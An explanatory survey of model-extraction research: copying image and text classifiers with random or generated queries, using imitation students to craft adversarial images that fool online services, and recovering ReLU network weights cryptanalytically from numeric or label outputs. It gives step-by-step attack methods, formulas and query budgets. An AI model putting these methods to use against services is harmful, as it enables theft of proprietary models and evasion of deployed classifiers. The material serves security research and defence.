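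The student's F1 score for finding answers rose from 79.1 to 85.8 with ten times as many random queries. F1 measures how much the student's answer overlaps with the correct one, and a perfect match scores 100.

The queries were only partly random. For the task with two sentences, Krishna and colleagues made the second by replacing three words of the first. For questions about a paragraph, they put words drawn from the paragraph between an opening word such as "what" and a question mark. They found that queries without these adjustments weren't enough. This may be another case of class coverage, because a teacher would probably rarely label one random string of words as implying an unrelated one.

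The student for yes-or-no questions didn't learn from random words at all. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a yes or no carries too little information for such a complex task, or that the teacher wasn't accurate enough. Even the student trained on Wikipedia text scored little better than the 62.1% it would get by always giving the more common answer, until 50 times as many queries raised its score to 72.7%. Withholding the probabilities made little difference, and students trained on Wikipedia text with hard labels still scored 91.3%, 77.1% and 66.0% on the three classification tasks.

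People couldn't make much sense of the nonsense questions. Krishna and colleagues trained five teachers that differed only in their random seed and picked random-word questions on which all five agreed. Three people matched the teachers' answer exactly 22% of the time, compared with 77% for real questions. The teachers also agreed less with each other on random questions, where their answers overlapped by 41.2 F1 on average, compared with 90.4 on real test questions. But their agreement helped to identify useful queries, because students trained on the random questions with the most agreement did better than students trained on the same number of others. This fits the earlier point that a label shared by separately trained networks is less likely to be peculiar to one of them.

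The student's agreement with its teacher supports the same conclusion. After training on random-word questions, the student matched the teacher more closely on real questions (78.1 F1) than on new random-word questions (50.5 F1), even though the real questions were less like its training data.

This is possible because the student had already been trained on a lot of language. Krishna and colleagues also trained a smaller network whose only earlier learning from ordinary text came from a ready-made table of word meanings. It scored 79.5 F1 when the teacher answered real questions and 55.9 when it answered random ones. Without the table, the scores were 70.3 and 43.2. So most of the success with random words depends on what the student learned before the first query, unlike the success of Frank and Davis's image students, which started from random weights. In *The Thieves on Sesame Street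 are Polyglots*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues used gibberish queries to copy a single-language teacher into a student already trained on several languages. Because of that earlier training, the student did far better than its teacher in several of the other languages.

Later tests with language models found that soft labels can teach a student even when the inputs are meaningless or unrelated to the task. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) used 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. There was no rule to learn, so the teacher, a version of the language model GPT-2, could only memorise the answers. A student of the same design was trained on the teacher's soft labels for 80% of the sequences. It then got more than 60% of the answers right on the sequences it had not seen, where guessing would give 0.1%. The soft labels for one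 sequence must therefore contain information about the answers the teacher had memorised for others. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student learned a numerical task from a teacher's next-word probabilities on unrelated text, after the experimenters had filtered out the digits. When student and teacher start from the same weights, this kind of transfer can have a different cause, which a later section covers.

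## How do attackers choose synthetic queries, and what is the resulting copy good for?

Plain noise is often a poor transfer set, so attackers have looked for better queries, either by altering a few real examples step by step or by training another network to generate inputs. The resulting copy needs to be accurate if it will be used in place of the original, but a much less accurate copy is often enough for finding inputs that fool the original.

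### Growing a training set from a few seeds

Papernot and colleagues wanted to fool image classifiers that they could reach only through an online service. They didn't have the classifiers' weights, so they couldn't directly calculate which small changes to an image would alter its label. Instead, they trained a student, calculated the changes that would fool it, and tried the altered images on the original classifier.

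They chose queries with a method that they named Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. (The Jacobian is the table of slopes showing how much each output of a network changes when each pixel changes.)

1. Collect a few seed images, such as ten of each digit, and have the teacher label them.
2. Train a student on all the images labelled so far.
3. For each image, calculate how the student's output for the teacher's chosen class changes with each pixel. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\lambda$ in the direction that raises this output.
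4. Have the teacher label the new images, add them to the collection, and return to step 2.

If $S_k$ is the collection after $k$ rounds, $f(x)$ is the teacher's label for $x$ and $p^S$ is the student's list of class probabilities, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \,\cup\, \big\{\, x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, p^S_{f(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_k \,\big\}.$$

The collection doubles each round, so six rounds turn 100 seeds into 6,400 images. Papernot and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On average, an image in the final collection has taken three of the six possible steps, so its pixels differ from the seed's by at most 0.3. Papernot and colleagues considered digits altered by that much still recognisable, so people could probably read most of these queries. One image in 64 has taken all six steps, and its pixels may differ from the seed's by up to 0.6.

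A positive step makes the student more confident in the teacher's label, which usually moves the image away from the student's decision boundary. Reversing the direction every few rounds worked better. In a test on a locally trained digit classifier, this raised the student's fidelity on test digits from 78.01% to 89.28%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels to the limits of their range. Reversing may also help because it moves images back towards the boundary, where labels are more informative. Extending only 400 randomly chosen images in each later round cut the queries needed for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600, and fidelity was still 82.90%.

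### The MetaMind test

For their main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a classifier on them with 94.97% accuracy. The service returned only hard labels and did not reveal the network's design. They attacked the classifier once with 150 seeds from the MNIST test set and once with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad.

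After training each student, they altered the MNIST test digits with the *fast gradient sign method*:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x)\big)$$

Here the loss measures how badly the student classifies $x$, so every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the student's answer worse. The last column below shows how many of the altered digits MetaMind's classifier got wrong when $\varepsilon$ was 0.3.

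| Seeds | Student's accuracy on seeds alone | Student's accuracy after six rounds | Altered digits that fooled MetaMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST digits | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The student trained from hand-drawn seeds misclassified a third of ordinary digits, but it was nearly as useful for fooling the target as the more accurate student.

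A linear classifier shows how this is possible. The attack uses only the sign of each slope, so the student has to indicate whether to lighten or darken a pixel, but not how much the pixel matters. If the student gets 60% of the signs right, and its mistakes fall evenly on important and unimportant pixels, the attack keeps a fifth of its full effect, because the wrong 40% cancel an equal share of the right 60%. Changing every pixel by 0.3 then moves the target's score as far as changes of 0.06 would if every sign were right. Such a student could still misclassify many digits.

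### How much accuracy matters for evasion

A student with low accuracy can be good enough to fool the target, but a more accurate one usually does better. Papernot and colleagues conclude that accuracy and success at fooling the target are not strongly correlated, because on traffic signs a student with 60.12% accuracy did about as well as, or better than, two with 71.42%. But when they compared nine student designs on digits, the correlation was about 0.88. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 83%, and the share of altered digits that fooled the target ranged from 43% to 76%.

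Success also depends on the size of the alteration. Against a locally trained digit classifier, the success rate rose from 22.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to 85.22% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the method on CIFAR-10 photographs in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, with changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Even with 150,000 queries, it fooled the target only 7% to 11% of the time. The high success rate against MetaMind was therefore due in large part to simple images and large alterations.

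The target must also have a weakness to exploit. When Papernot and colleagues trained a target digit classifier on images altered by up to 0.3, only 1.31% of the altered images made to fool the student also fooled the target, although 93.55% fooled the student. The student had learned from the target's labels without acquiring its resistance to alterations. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) describes a method for copying both a target's accuracy and its robustness using only hard labels and no natural images.

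Very simple students can be enough to attack simple targets. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train logistic regression students to imitate digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the images altered to fool these students, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

The method is still not good at producing a copy for everyday use. Neither MetaMind student came close to the original's 94.97% accuracy. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) reports that on harder data, students trained with this method reached only 13% to 69% of their teachers' accuracy.

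### Training a network to find disagreements

The data-free method of Truong and colleagues, which they named DFME, needs no seeds. It adds a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which teacher $T$ and student $S$ disagree, and trains the student to agree with the teacher on those images:

$$\min_{S}\;\max_{G}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\,L\big(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

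$L$ measures the disagreement between the student and the teacher. Once the student has learned the teacher's answers to one kind of image, the generator has to find another kind on which they still differ, so the attack uses few queries on images whose labels the student can already predict.

Training the generator requires knowing how a change in each pixel would affect the disagreement. The attacker can calculate the student's part of this directly, but the teacher's part depends on weights that the attacker can't see. The attacker therefore measures it, by moving the image a tiny distance $\delta$ in a random direction $u$ and querying the teacher again:

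$$\nabla_x L \;\approx\; d\;\frac{L(x+\delta u) - L(x)}{\delta}\;u$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these, whereas the generator has millions of weights, so it is much cheaper to estimate slopes for the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation then works out how to change the generator's weights to produce the desired change in the image.

Averaging over several random directions gives a better estimate but takes more queries. Truong and colleagues found that one direction per image was enough. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the steepest one, but the measurement shows whether to go forwards or backwards along it. When they reversed this choice at random half the time, the student's accuracy never exceeded 20%. With one direction, 71% of the queries went towards training the student, which reached 85% accuracy after about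 10 million queries. With ten, 31% went towards training, and reaching 85% took 20 million.

### Why the measure of disagreement matters

KL divergence, the usual measure in distillation, becomes flat as the student approaches the teacher. If their scores differ by a small amount $h$, the divergence is roughly proportional to $h^2$ and its slope to $h$, so the generator gets a weaker and weaker signal as the copy improves. Truong and colleagues instead used the $\ell_1$ loss, which adds up the absolute differences between the teacher's scores $v_i$ and the student's scores $s_i$ before the softmax:

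$$L_{\ell_1} = \sum_i |v_i - s_i|$$

The slope of $|v_i - s_i|$ stays the same size however small the difference is. In the reported measurements, the signal still weakened as the student improved, but more slowly and by less than with KL divergence.

A service that returns probabilities doesn't reveal the scores directly. Taking logarithms recovers them except for an unknown constant, which is the same for every class. Truong and colleagues found that the true scores average almost exactly zero in the networks they checked, so subtracting the average removes the constant:

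$$v_i \;\approx\; \ln p_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln p_j$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. After 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the student had 88.1% accuracy with the $\ell_1$ loss and 76.7% with KL divergence, compared with the teacher's 95.5%. Leaving out the subtraction reduced the 88.1% to 73.2%. On house-number digits, 2 million queries gave 95.2% with the $\ell_1$ loss and 84.7% with KL divergence, and the teacher had 96.2%. The improvement over untrained noise was far larger on CIFAR-10 than on house numbers.

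These query counts leave out the attempts needed to choose good settings. Truong and colleagues note that accuracy can be sensitive to those settings.

### The dispute over MAZE

Kariyappa and colleagues developed MAZE at about the same time. It also trains a generator to maximise disagreement and estimates slopes from queries, but uses KL divergence. They reported students with 91% to 99% of their teachers' accuracy on four image tasks, including CIFAR-10.

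Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE from its published description, and report that Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share the code. Their version reached 91.1% accuracy on house numbers, or 95% of the teacher's accuracy, in line with the original claim, but only 45.6% on CIFAR-10. KL divergence can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, because Truong and colleagues' own method reached 76.7% with it.

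Their own result was also hard to reproduce later. They reported 89.9% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, but Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, got 59.09% using the same method and number of queries. A mismatch in pixel ranges may be one reason. The generator produces values between −1 and 1, and Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac did not rescale the teacher's data to match, because a real attacker would rarely know the exact range a teacher expects.

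These failures suggest that the attack depends on details that an outsider would struggle to get right, though they don't show that either original result was wrong.

### Working from hard labels

Estimating slopes this way fails if the service returns only hard labels. A tiny change to an image almost never changes its top class, so the measured difference is zero and the generator learns nothing.

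Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, used the student's slopes in place of the teacher's. They also trained the generator to cover all the classes, by minimising

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the student's average probability for class $j$ over a batch of images. This is lowest when all the averages are equal, so the generator learns to avoid the uneven labels that noise tends to get. The attack used about 8 million queries on CIFAR-10, whereas an earlier hard-label method had needed 4 billion.

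*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes one of a group of methods that train two students and search for images on which they disagree. When they do, at least one student's answer must differ from the teacher's. The attacker can calculate both students' gradients, so finding these images takes no queries, and the teacher is queried only to label them.

*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends DisGUIDE, an earlier two-student method. It uses eight generators, so that one generator's errors don't spoil all the training data. In each round they produce 1,000 images, and the teacher labels 250 of them. The attacker tries to pick equal numbers from every class that the students predict, favouring images on which the students disagree most. The students also train repeatedly on stored answers from earlier rounds, balanced by class. The attacker doesn't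 need to know how many classes there are, because the students gain an output whenever the teacher returns a new label.

### A copy whose quality the attacker cannot check

The generator keeps changing during the attack, so the student trains on a shifting set of images and its accuracy on real photographs can swing widely. In one run of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac measured accuracies of 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without natural data has no test set, so can't tell which version of the student to keep.

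Their own method, MetaDFME, makes the generator change more gradually. In each round, a temporary copy of the generator takes two training steps and produces the queries. The permanent generator then moves only part of the way towards the copy, which encourages it to keep features that remain useful from round to round. Over the last quarter of the attack, the student's average accuracy was 82.95% (95% confidence interval ±0.35 points), compared with 80.94% (±0.73) for DisGUIDE.

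The table compares results on CIFAR-10 for methods that train a generator from nothing.

| Method | Labels | Queries | Student's accuracy | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME (2020) | soft | 20 million | 88.1% | original |
| DFME | soft | 30 million | 59.09% | later re-run |
| MAZE (2020) | soft | 20 million | 45.6% | re-run without the original code |
| DisGUIDE (2023) | hard | 8 million | 87.93% | original |
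| DisGUIDE | hard | 10 million | 81.82% | later re-run |
| CaBaGE (2024) | soft | 20 million | 94.36% | original |
| CaBaGE | hard | 8 million | 89.28% | original |
| CaBaGE | hard | 250,000 | 26.03% | original |
| MetaDFME (2025) | hard | 10 million | 85.24% | original |

MetaDFME and CaBaGE were tested under different conditions, which may explain why MetaDFME appears to do worse. According to Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, CaBaGE's larger tests followed DisGUIDE's setup, in which the teacher's data had the same range as the generator's images. When they re-ran DisGUIDE without matching the ranges, it lost about six points. Under comparable conditions, CaBaGE beat DisGUIDE by 1.35 points and MetaDFME beat DisGUIDE by 3.42.

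All of these methods need millions of queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier well. Some reports of much smaller numbers result from a counting error. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the code for IDEAL, a method designed for small budgets, could send the teacher up to 162 shifted and mirrored versions of an image and count them as one query. Without the extra versions, IDEAL's students reached 20% to 26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries.

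*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) still ranks data-free attacks as the hardest case for an attacker. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that these attacks are no longer limited to images, and cites both the attacks on text classifiers that used random words and a method that copies recommendation systems.

### What the generated images look like

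People would probably not recognise the images that DFME's generator produces. Truong and colleagues show four from near the end of the CIFAR-10 attack and report that they do not resemble the photographs the teacher was trained on. The generator is trained only to find inputs on which the teacher and the copy disagree, so nothing in its objective rewards resemblance to real objects.

Other methods do reward it. Sanyal and colleagues trained their generator to imitate either unrelated photographs or overlapping shapes on a plain background. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* argues that an attack using even the shapes is not truly data-free. The shapes do provide some prior information about images, such as the presence of edges and flat areas, but anyone can draw them without knowing anything about the teacher's task.

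Some recent attackers start with recognisable pictures. Shi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes images from text, to produce 200,000 pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name. They trained a student on these pictures with the class names as labels, and it reached 80.6% on CIFAR-10 before they queried the teacher. With 5,000 hard labels from the teacher it reached 81.51%, while five generator-based methods given the same number of labels scored between 10% and 13%. With 5,000 soft labels, the student reached 88.8%.

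Very little of the 81.51% came from the teacher. Stable Diffusion had already learned from other people's photographs what trucks and frogs look like, and the student learned it from Stable Diffusion. This works only if the attacker knows the classes and the image model can draw them. An attacker who faces unnamed classes, or specialised images that no public model can produce, would still need the other kind of query.

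In the images shown in *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026), the first queries from an untrained generator look like static, while those from Stable Diffusion already look like digits. The paper's accuracy figures for older methods are harder to accept. It lists DFME at 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after only 100,000 hard labels, although DFME needs soft labels to estimate slopes and CaBaGE reached only 26% accuracy with 250,000 queries.

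### Copying the task and copying the mistakes

Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac distinguish two motives for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a copy that does the job accurately. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to find the original's weaknesses, which is easier with a copy that makes the same mistakes.

Longer training doesn't necessarily improve both accuracy and evasion. As Shi and colleagues trained their student on generated pictures, its accuracy kept rising, but its success at fooling the target peaked within the first five passes and then slowly declined. They recommend stopping early if the aim is evasion.

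The best data-free copies reproduce many of the teacher's mistakes. In Rosenthal and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results with soft labels, the student had 75.96% accuracy and its teacher 77.52%, and the two agreed on 89.56% of the test photographs. Both were right on at most 75.96% of the photographs, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 13.6%. The student therefore repeated at least 60% of the teacher's mistakes, although it had never trained on a photograph.

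These shared mistakes are useful to someone doing reconnaissance, though to a thief they are just errors in the product. If the person doing reconnaissance finds an ordinary, unaltered photograph that the student gets wrong, there is at least a 57% chance that the teacher gives the same wrong answer.

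## Can a network's exact weights be recovered from arbitrary inputs?

The students in the last two sections were trained to imitate a teacher's answers. For some small networks, an attacker can instead calculate the teacher's weights, apart from differences that never affect its output. The queries can be any numbers, so the attacker needs no natural data. An attacker who queries a handwriting-recognition network only with static can therefore get a network that reads handwriting just as the original does.

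With linear models, an attacker could solve one equation per weight. A neural network as a whole isn't linear, but the kind that researchers have attacked most is made of linear pieces. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$$

A neuron is off when its sum is negative and on when the sum is positive. While no neuron switches, the network's output changes linearly with its input. A *critical point* is an input at which one neuron's sum is exactly zero. The slope of the output changes abruptly there.

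### One neuron

Take a network with one input and one neuron:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\, 2x - 4) + 1$$

The neuron switches on at $x = 2$. Below that, the output is always 1. Above it, $f(x) = 6x - 11$. An attacker who queries $x = 0, 1, 3$ and $4$ gets the answers 1, 1, 7 and 13. The first two points lie on a flat line and the last two on a line with slope 6, and these lines meet at $x = 2$. If the attacker knows that there is only one neuron, these four answers determine the function everywhere.

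The network's outputs don't determine the separate weights 3 and 2. The formula $6\max(0, x - 2) + 1$ matches the original network's output for every $x$, so queries can't distinguish the two networks. Recovering "exact" weights therefore means recovering them up to this kind of rescaling and the order of the neurons in a layer.

The neuron's sign is harder to recover. The formula $3\max(0,\, 4 - 2x) + 1$ also bends at $x = 2$, but its slope goes from −6 to 0. In both cases the slope rises by 6. With a single neuron, the flat side shows where the neuron is off. In a larger network, the other neurons add their own slopes, so neither side is flat and the attacker sees only the rise.

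### Peeling off the layers

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extends this idea to networks with several layers. It treats the problem like breaking a cipher when the attacker can choose which messages are encrypted. The attack requires the network's numerical output.

1. Choose a random straight line through the input space and search along it for changes in slope. Each one is a critical point.
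2. At each critical point, measure how much the slope changes in the direction of each input value. The other neurons don't switch there, so their contributions cancel. For $3\max(0,\, 2x + 5y - 4)$, the slope changes by 6 in the $x$ direction and 15 in the $y$ direction, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to 5. The position of the critical point then gives the bias.
3. Keep the sets of weights that turn up more than once. Critical points of the same first-layer neuron give matching weights, while those of deeper neurons give results that don't match.
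4. Find the sign of each neuron.
5. Use the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next one, and repeat the process there.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can't set their inputs freely. About half the neurons in the previous layer are off for any given input, so each critical point reveals only some of the weights, and the attacker has to combine several points. Errors also grow, from about one in a million in the first layer to one in ten thousand in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore refined each layer before moving on to the next.

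The largest network attacked had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters (weights and biases), and was trained on MNIST. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000004. The deepest network attacked had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters, and the attack took about 230,000 queries.

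The linear pieces of a ReLU network share their weights, whereas each piece of the earlier boundary that bends outside the data region had its own slope and intercept. The network's 128 neurons can be on or off in up to $2^{128}$ combinations, each with its own linear formula, but the same 100,480 numbers determine all of these formulas. An attacker who recovers a neuron's weights using static therefore also knows how that neuron responds to digits.

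### Finding the signs

If each layer is sufficiently smaller than the one before, the attacker can find a change to the input that affects only one neuron in the target layer. If the output then stays the same, that neuron is off, which reveals its sign. Most networks don't shrink enough for this, and for those the 2020 attack tried every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ combinations (about $10^{77}$).

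*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for this search. Its main method starts at a critical point and moves the input slightly in the direction that changes the target neuron's sum the most, then in the opposite direction. The neuron passes on only one of these changes, so the direction with the larger effect on the output is probably the one that switches the neuron on. Other neurons can obscure the difference, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes the majority result. At three queries per point, a layer of 256 neurons needs 153,600 queries, on top of those used to find the critical points.

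They tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. The method got 1,277 of the 1,280 signs in the third to seventh layers right, and the three errors were among the results it had marked as doubtful. Faster methods handled the other layers, and finding all the signs would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

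The experiment was not a complete extraction, because it assumed that the attacker already knew every neuron's weights apart from the sign. Its searches for critical points also started from CIFAR-10 photographs, although the method allows any starting input. In 2026, Liu and colleagues demonstrated complete extraction of trained networks from numerical outputs, according to a later paper by Ito, Miura and Todo.

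### When the service returns only the class name

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov expected that returning only the top label would easily break their attack. If a neuron switches in the middle of the region that the network labels "dog", the label stays "dog" and there is no slope to measure. As in Baum and Lang's 1990 algorithm, the attacker can learn only where the label changes.

But the decision boundary of a ReLU network also bends where a neuron switches. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and outputs "yes" if $y > f(x)$, with $f$ from the example above. Its decision boundary is the graph of $f$. An attacker who searches for the boundary at $x = 0, 1, 3$ and $4$ finds it at $y = 1, 1, 7$ and $13$, which again gives a bend at $x = 2$. Finding each value of $y$ takes a binary search instead of a single query.

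*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses *dual points* in place of ordinary critical points. A dual point is a critical point that also lies on the decision boundary.

1. Take two random inputs with different labels and use a binary search to find a boundary point between them.
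2. Find another boundary point nearby, and follow the line through both points until it leaves the boundary. The boundary has bent there, so this is a dual point.
3. Measure the boundary's orientation on each side of the bend. This takes a binary search for each input value, so a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 searches per side.
4. Group the dual points that belong to the same neuron. In the first layer, a single dual point leaves a whole plane of possible directions for the neuron's weights, and a second one generally settles the direction.
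5. To find the sign, follow the boundary away from the dual point in both directions. Neurons in later layers tend to switch sooner on the side where the target neuron is on. The attacker combines the results from 100 to 1,000 dual points.

An earlier attack, described in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), also used points on the decision boundary, but it needed exponential time and handled at most four neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues report extracting a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons and 935,370 parameters in polynomial time.

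An outsider could not have repeated that experiment. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the sign-finding test on trained networks calculated the boundary's orientation from the true weights and looked inside the network to see when neurons switched. The reported running time also left out the grouping of dual points, which would have taken weeks. Carlini and colleagues have since added a demonstration without inside access, but on an artificial network whose weights were not learned from data.

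Some properties of a classifier can't be recovered from its labels. Adding the same amount to every class's score, or multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, leaves every label unchanged. A copy could therefore match all of the original's labels and still assign 99% confidence where the original assigns 70%.

### Neurons that never switch

The attack needs dual points for every neuron, so the attacker must be able to find inputs at which each neuron switches on or off. In October 2025, Ito, Miura and Todo showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this requirement becomes unrealistic in deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks on MNIST and on clothing images, and measured how often each neuron was on for random inputs. The probability that the most extreme neurons would switch fell exponentially with depth.

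The number of dual points found for a neuron was roughly proportional to $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the neuron is on. For a neuron that is on half the time, this expression equals 0.5. For one that is off for one input in a million, it is about 0.000002, so its dual points turn up about 250,000 times less often.

An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. But every neuron in the next layer may use the value of an always-on neuron, so an attacker who leaves one out will get the next layer's weights wrong, and the errors carry through to later layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no always-on neurons in their trained networks and expected the next layer to absorb any that did occur. Ito and colleagues show that, with hard labels, missing even one can stop the attack.

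They conclude that the hard-label attack doesn't always run in polynomial time. As a workaround, they propose working out an always-on neuron's weights from the dual points of neurons in the next layer. The copy gives the same outputs as the original as long as the neurons that seemed never to switch really don't.

An attack that uses no natural data may miss neurons that matter for natural inputs. A neuron that stays off for a billion samples of Gaussian noise could still switch on for a handwritten 7. A copy without that neuron would match the original on nearly all noise but differ on that digit.

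### Progress in 2026

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, group dual points much faster than the original method, which runs a slow test on pairs of points. Their quickest method roughly estimates the neuron's weights from each dual point alone, then groups points whose estimates are nearly parallel. For 2,000 dual points this took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original method.

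They also attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so dual points from different positions can help recover the same weights. Using only hard labels, they recovered the two convolutional layers in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. These layers contain only 2,550 weights, excluding biases, so the attack used about 800,000 queries per weight. At Amazon's price of \$0.0001 per query, it would cost about \$209,000. They did not recover the fully connected layers that follow.

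In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported the first complete hard-label extraction of trained deep networks without inside access. Their new method for finding signs reuses boundary orientations the attacker has already measured, so it usually needs no further queries. With 50 dual points per neuron, it got 506 of 510 signs right in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. The complete attack worked on smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST or clothing images. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs.

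Nearly all these attacks assume the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement for fully connected networks that return numerical outputs. The attack guesses the size of a layer and checks the resulting weights. If the layer has 20 neurons and the guess is 25, the weights recovered for each neuron in the next layer end in five zeros. Keeping the architecture secret is therefore weak protection for such a network. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks.

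An attacker who recovers only some of the weights can try to learn the rest by distillation. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, an October 2026 draft, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues kept the recovered weight directions and trained the other parts of the copy on the original's labels. Their copies of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the originals 56.40% and 58.29% of the time. The copies beat ordinary distillation on three measures, but the extraction stage had access to the originals' weights and internal values.

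Biswas and colleagues also show that agreement is poor evidence of exact recovery. When they stopped using the original's weights to find the signs, more of the signs were wrong, but the finished copy's agreement was still high because training had made up for the mistakes.

### How far this is from deployed models

The table compares the main demonstrations. The parameter count in the last row assumes that the network takes all 784 pixels as input.

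| Year | Network | Parameters | Output used | What the experiment recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MNIST, one hidden layer | 100,480 | numerical | all weights |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10, eight hidden layers | 1,249,802 | numerical | signs only |
| 2024 | CIFAR-10, four hidden layers | 935,370 | label | all weights, with inside access |
| 2026 | LeNet-5, convolutional layers | 2,550 | label | all weights in those layers |
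| 2026 | MNIST, four or six hidden layers | about 14,000 | label | all neurons except those almost always off |

The largest complete trained network extracted from hard labels without inside access therefore has about 14,000 parameters. ResNet-50, the image classifier that Frank and Davis used as a teacher, has about 25 million, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Even the 2023 network was small by these standards, and it classified only 52% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, because fully connected networks are poorly suited to photographs.

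The attacks also need to submit inputs with many decimal places and rely on the network calculating at high precision. A service that accepts ordinary image files rounds every pixel to one of 256 shades, which is too coarse to locate a bend precisely. Text is harder still because there is nothing halfway between two words, so the attacker can't measure a slope. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed both text and transformers, the design behind current language models, as open problems.

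The attacks also need activation functions with sharp bends, because smooth functions have no critical points. BERT uses a smooth function and takes words as input, so these methods can't recover its weights. However, Krishna and colleagues' student models learned to imitate versions of BERT from random words.

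## Do synthetic queries make copying a model cheaper, and can a service refuse to answer them?

The hard-label attack on LeNet-5 would cost far more than training such a small network from scratch. Papers on model extraction usually assume that the attacker wants to save money. Shafran and colleagues examined this assumption for attackers who want an accurate copy. They concluded that the attacker's costs are comparable to the model owner's, so researchers often exaggerate the threat.

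### What an attacker can afford to pay for a label

In their analysis, copying saves money only if the attacker's inputs cost less to collect and label than the owner's did:

$$n_a\,(l_a + c_a) \;<\; n\,(l + c)$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $l$ is the price of one label, $c$ is the cost of collecting one input, and the subscript $a$ marks the attacker's figures. For CIFAR-10, collection costs almost nothing, because anyone can download pictures of cats and lorries. Amazon's labelling service charged 4 cents per image, so labels for all 60,000 images would cost \$2,400.

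Synthetic queries cost nothing to collect either, but DFME, Truong and colleagues' generator-based attack, needs 20 million of them, so it saves money only if a label costs less than \$2,400 / 20,000,000, or \$0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 natural images would break even at \$0.80 per label.

The two copies would differ in quality, however. Students that Shafran and colleagues trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 5,000 photographs, reached only 79.21% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 95.54%, so 3,000 photographs would produce a poor copy. Students trained on half the set, or 25,000 photographs, reached 92.09%, but buying that many lowers the break-even price to just under 10 cents.

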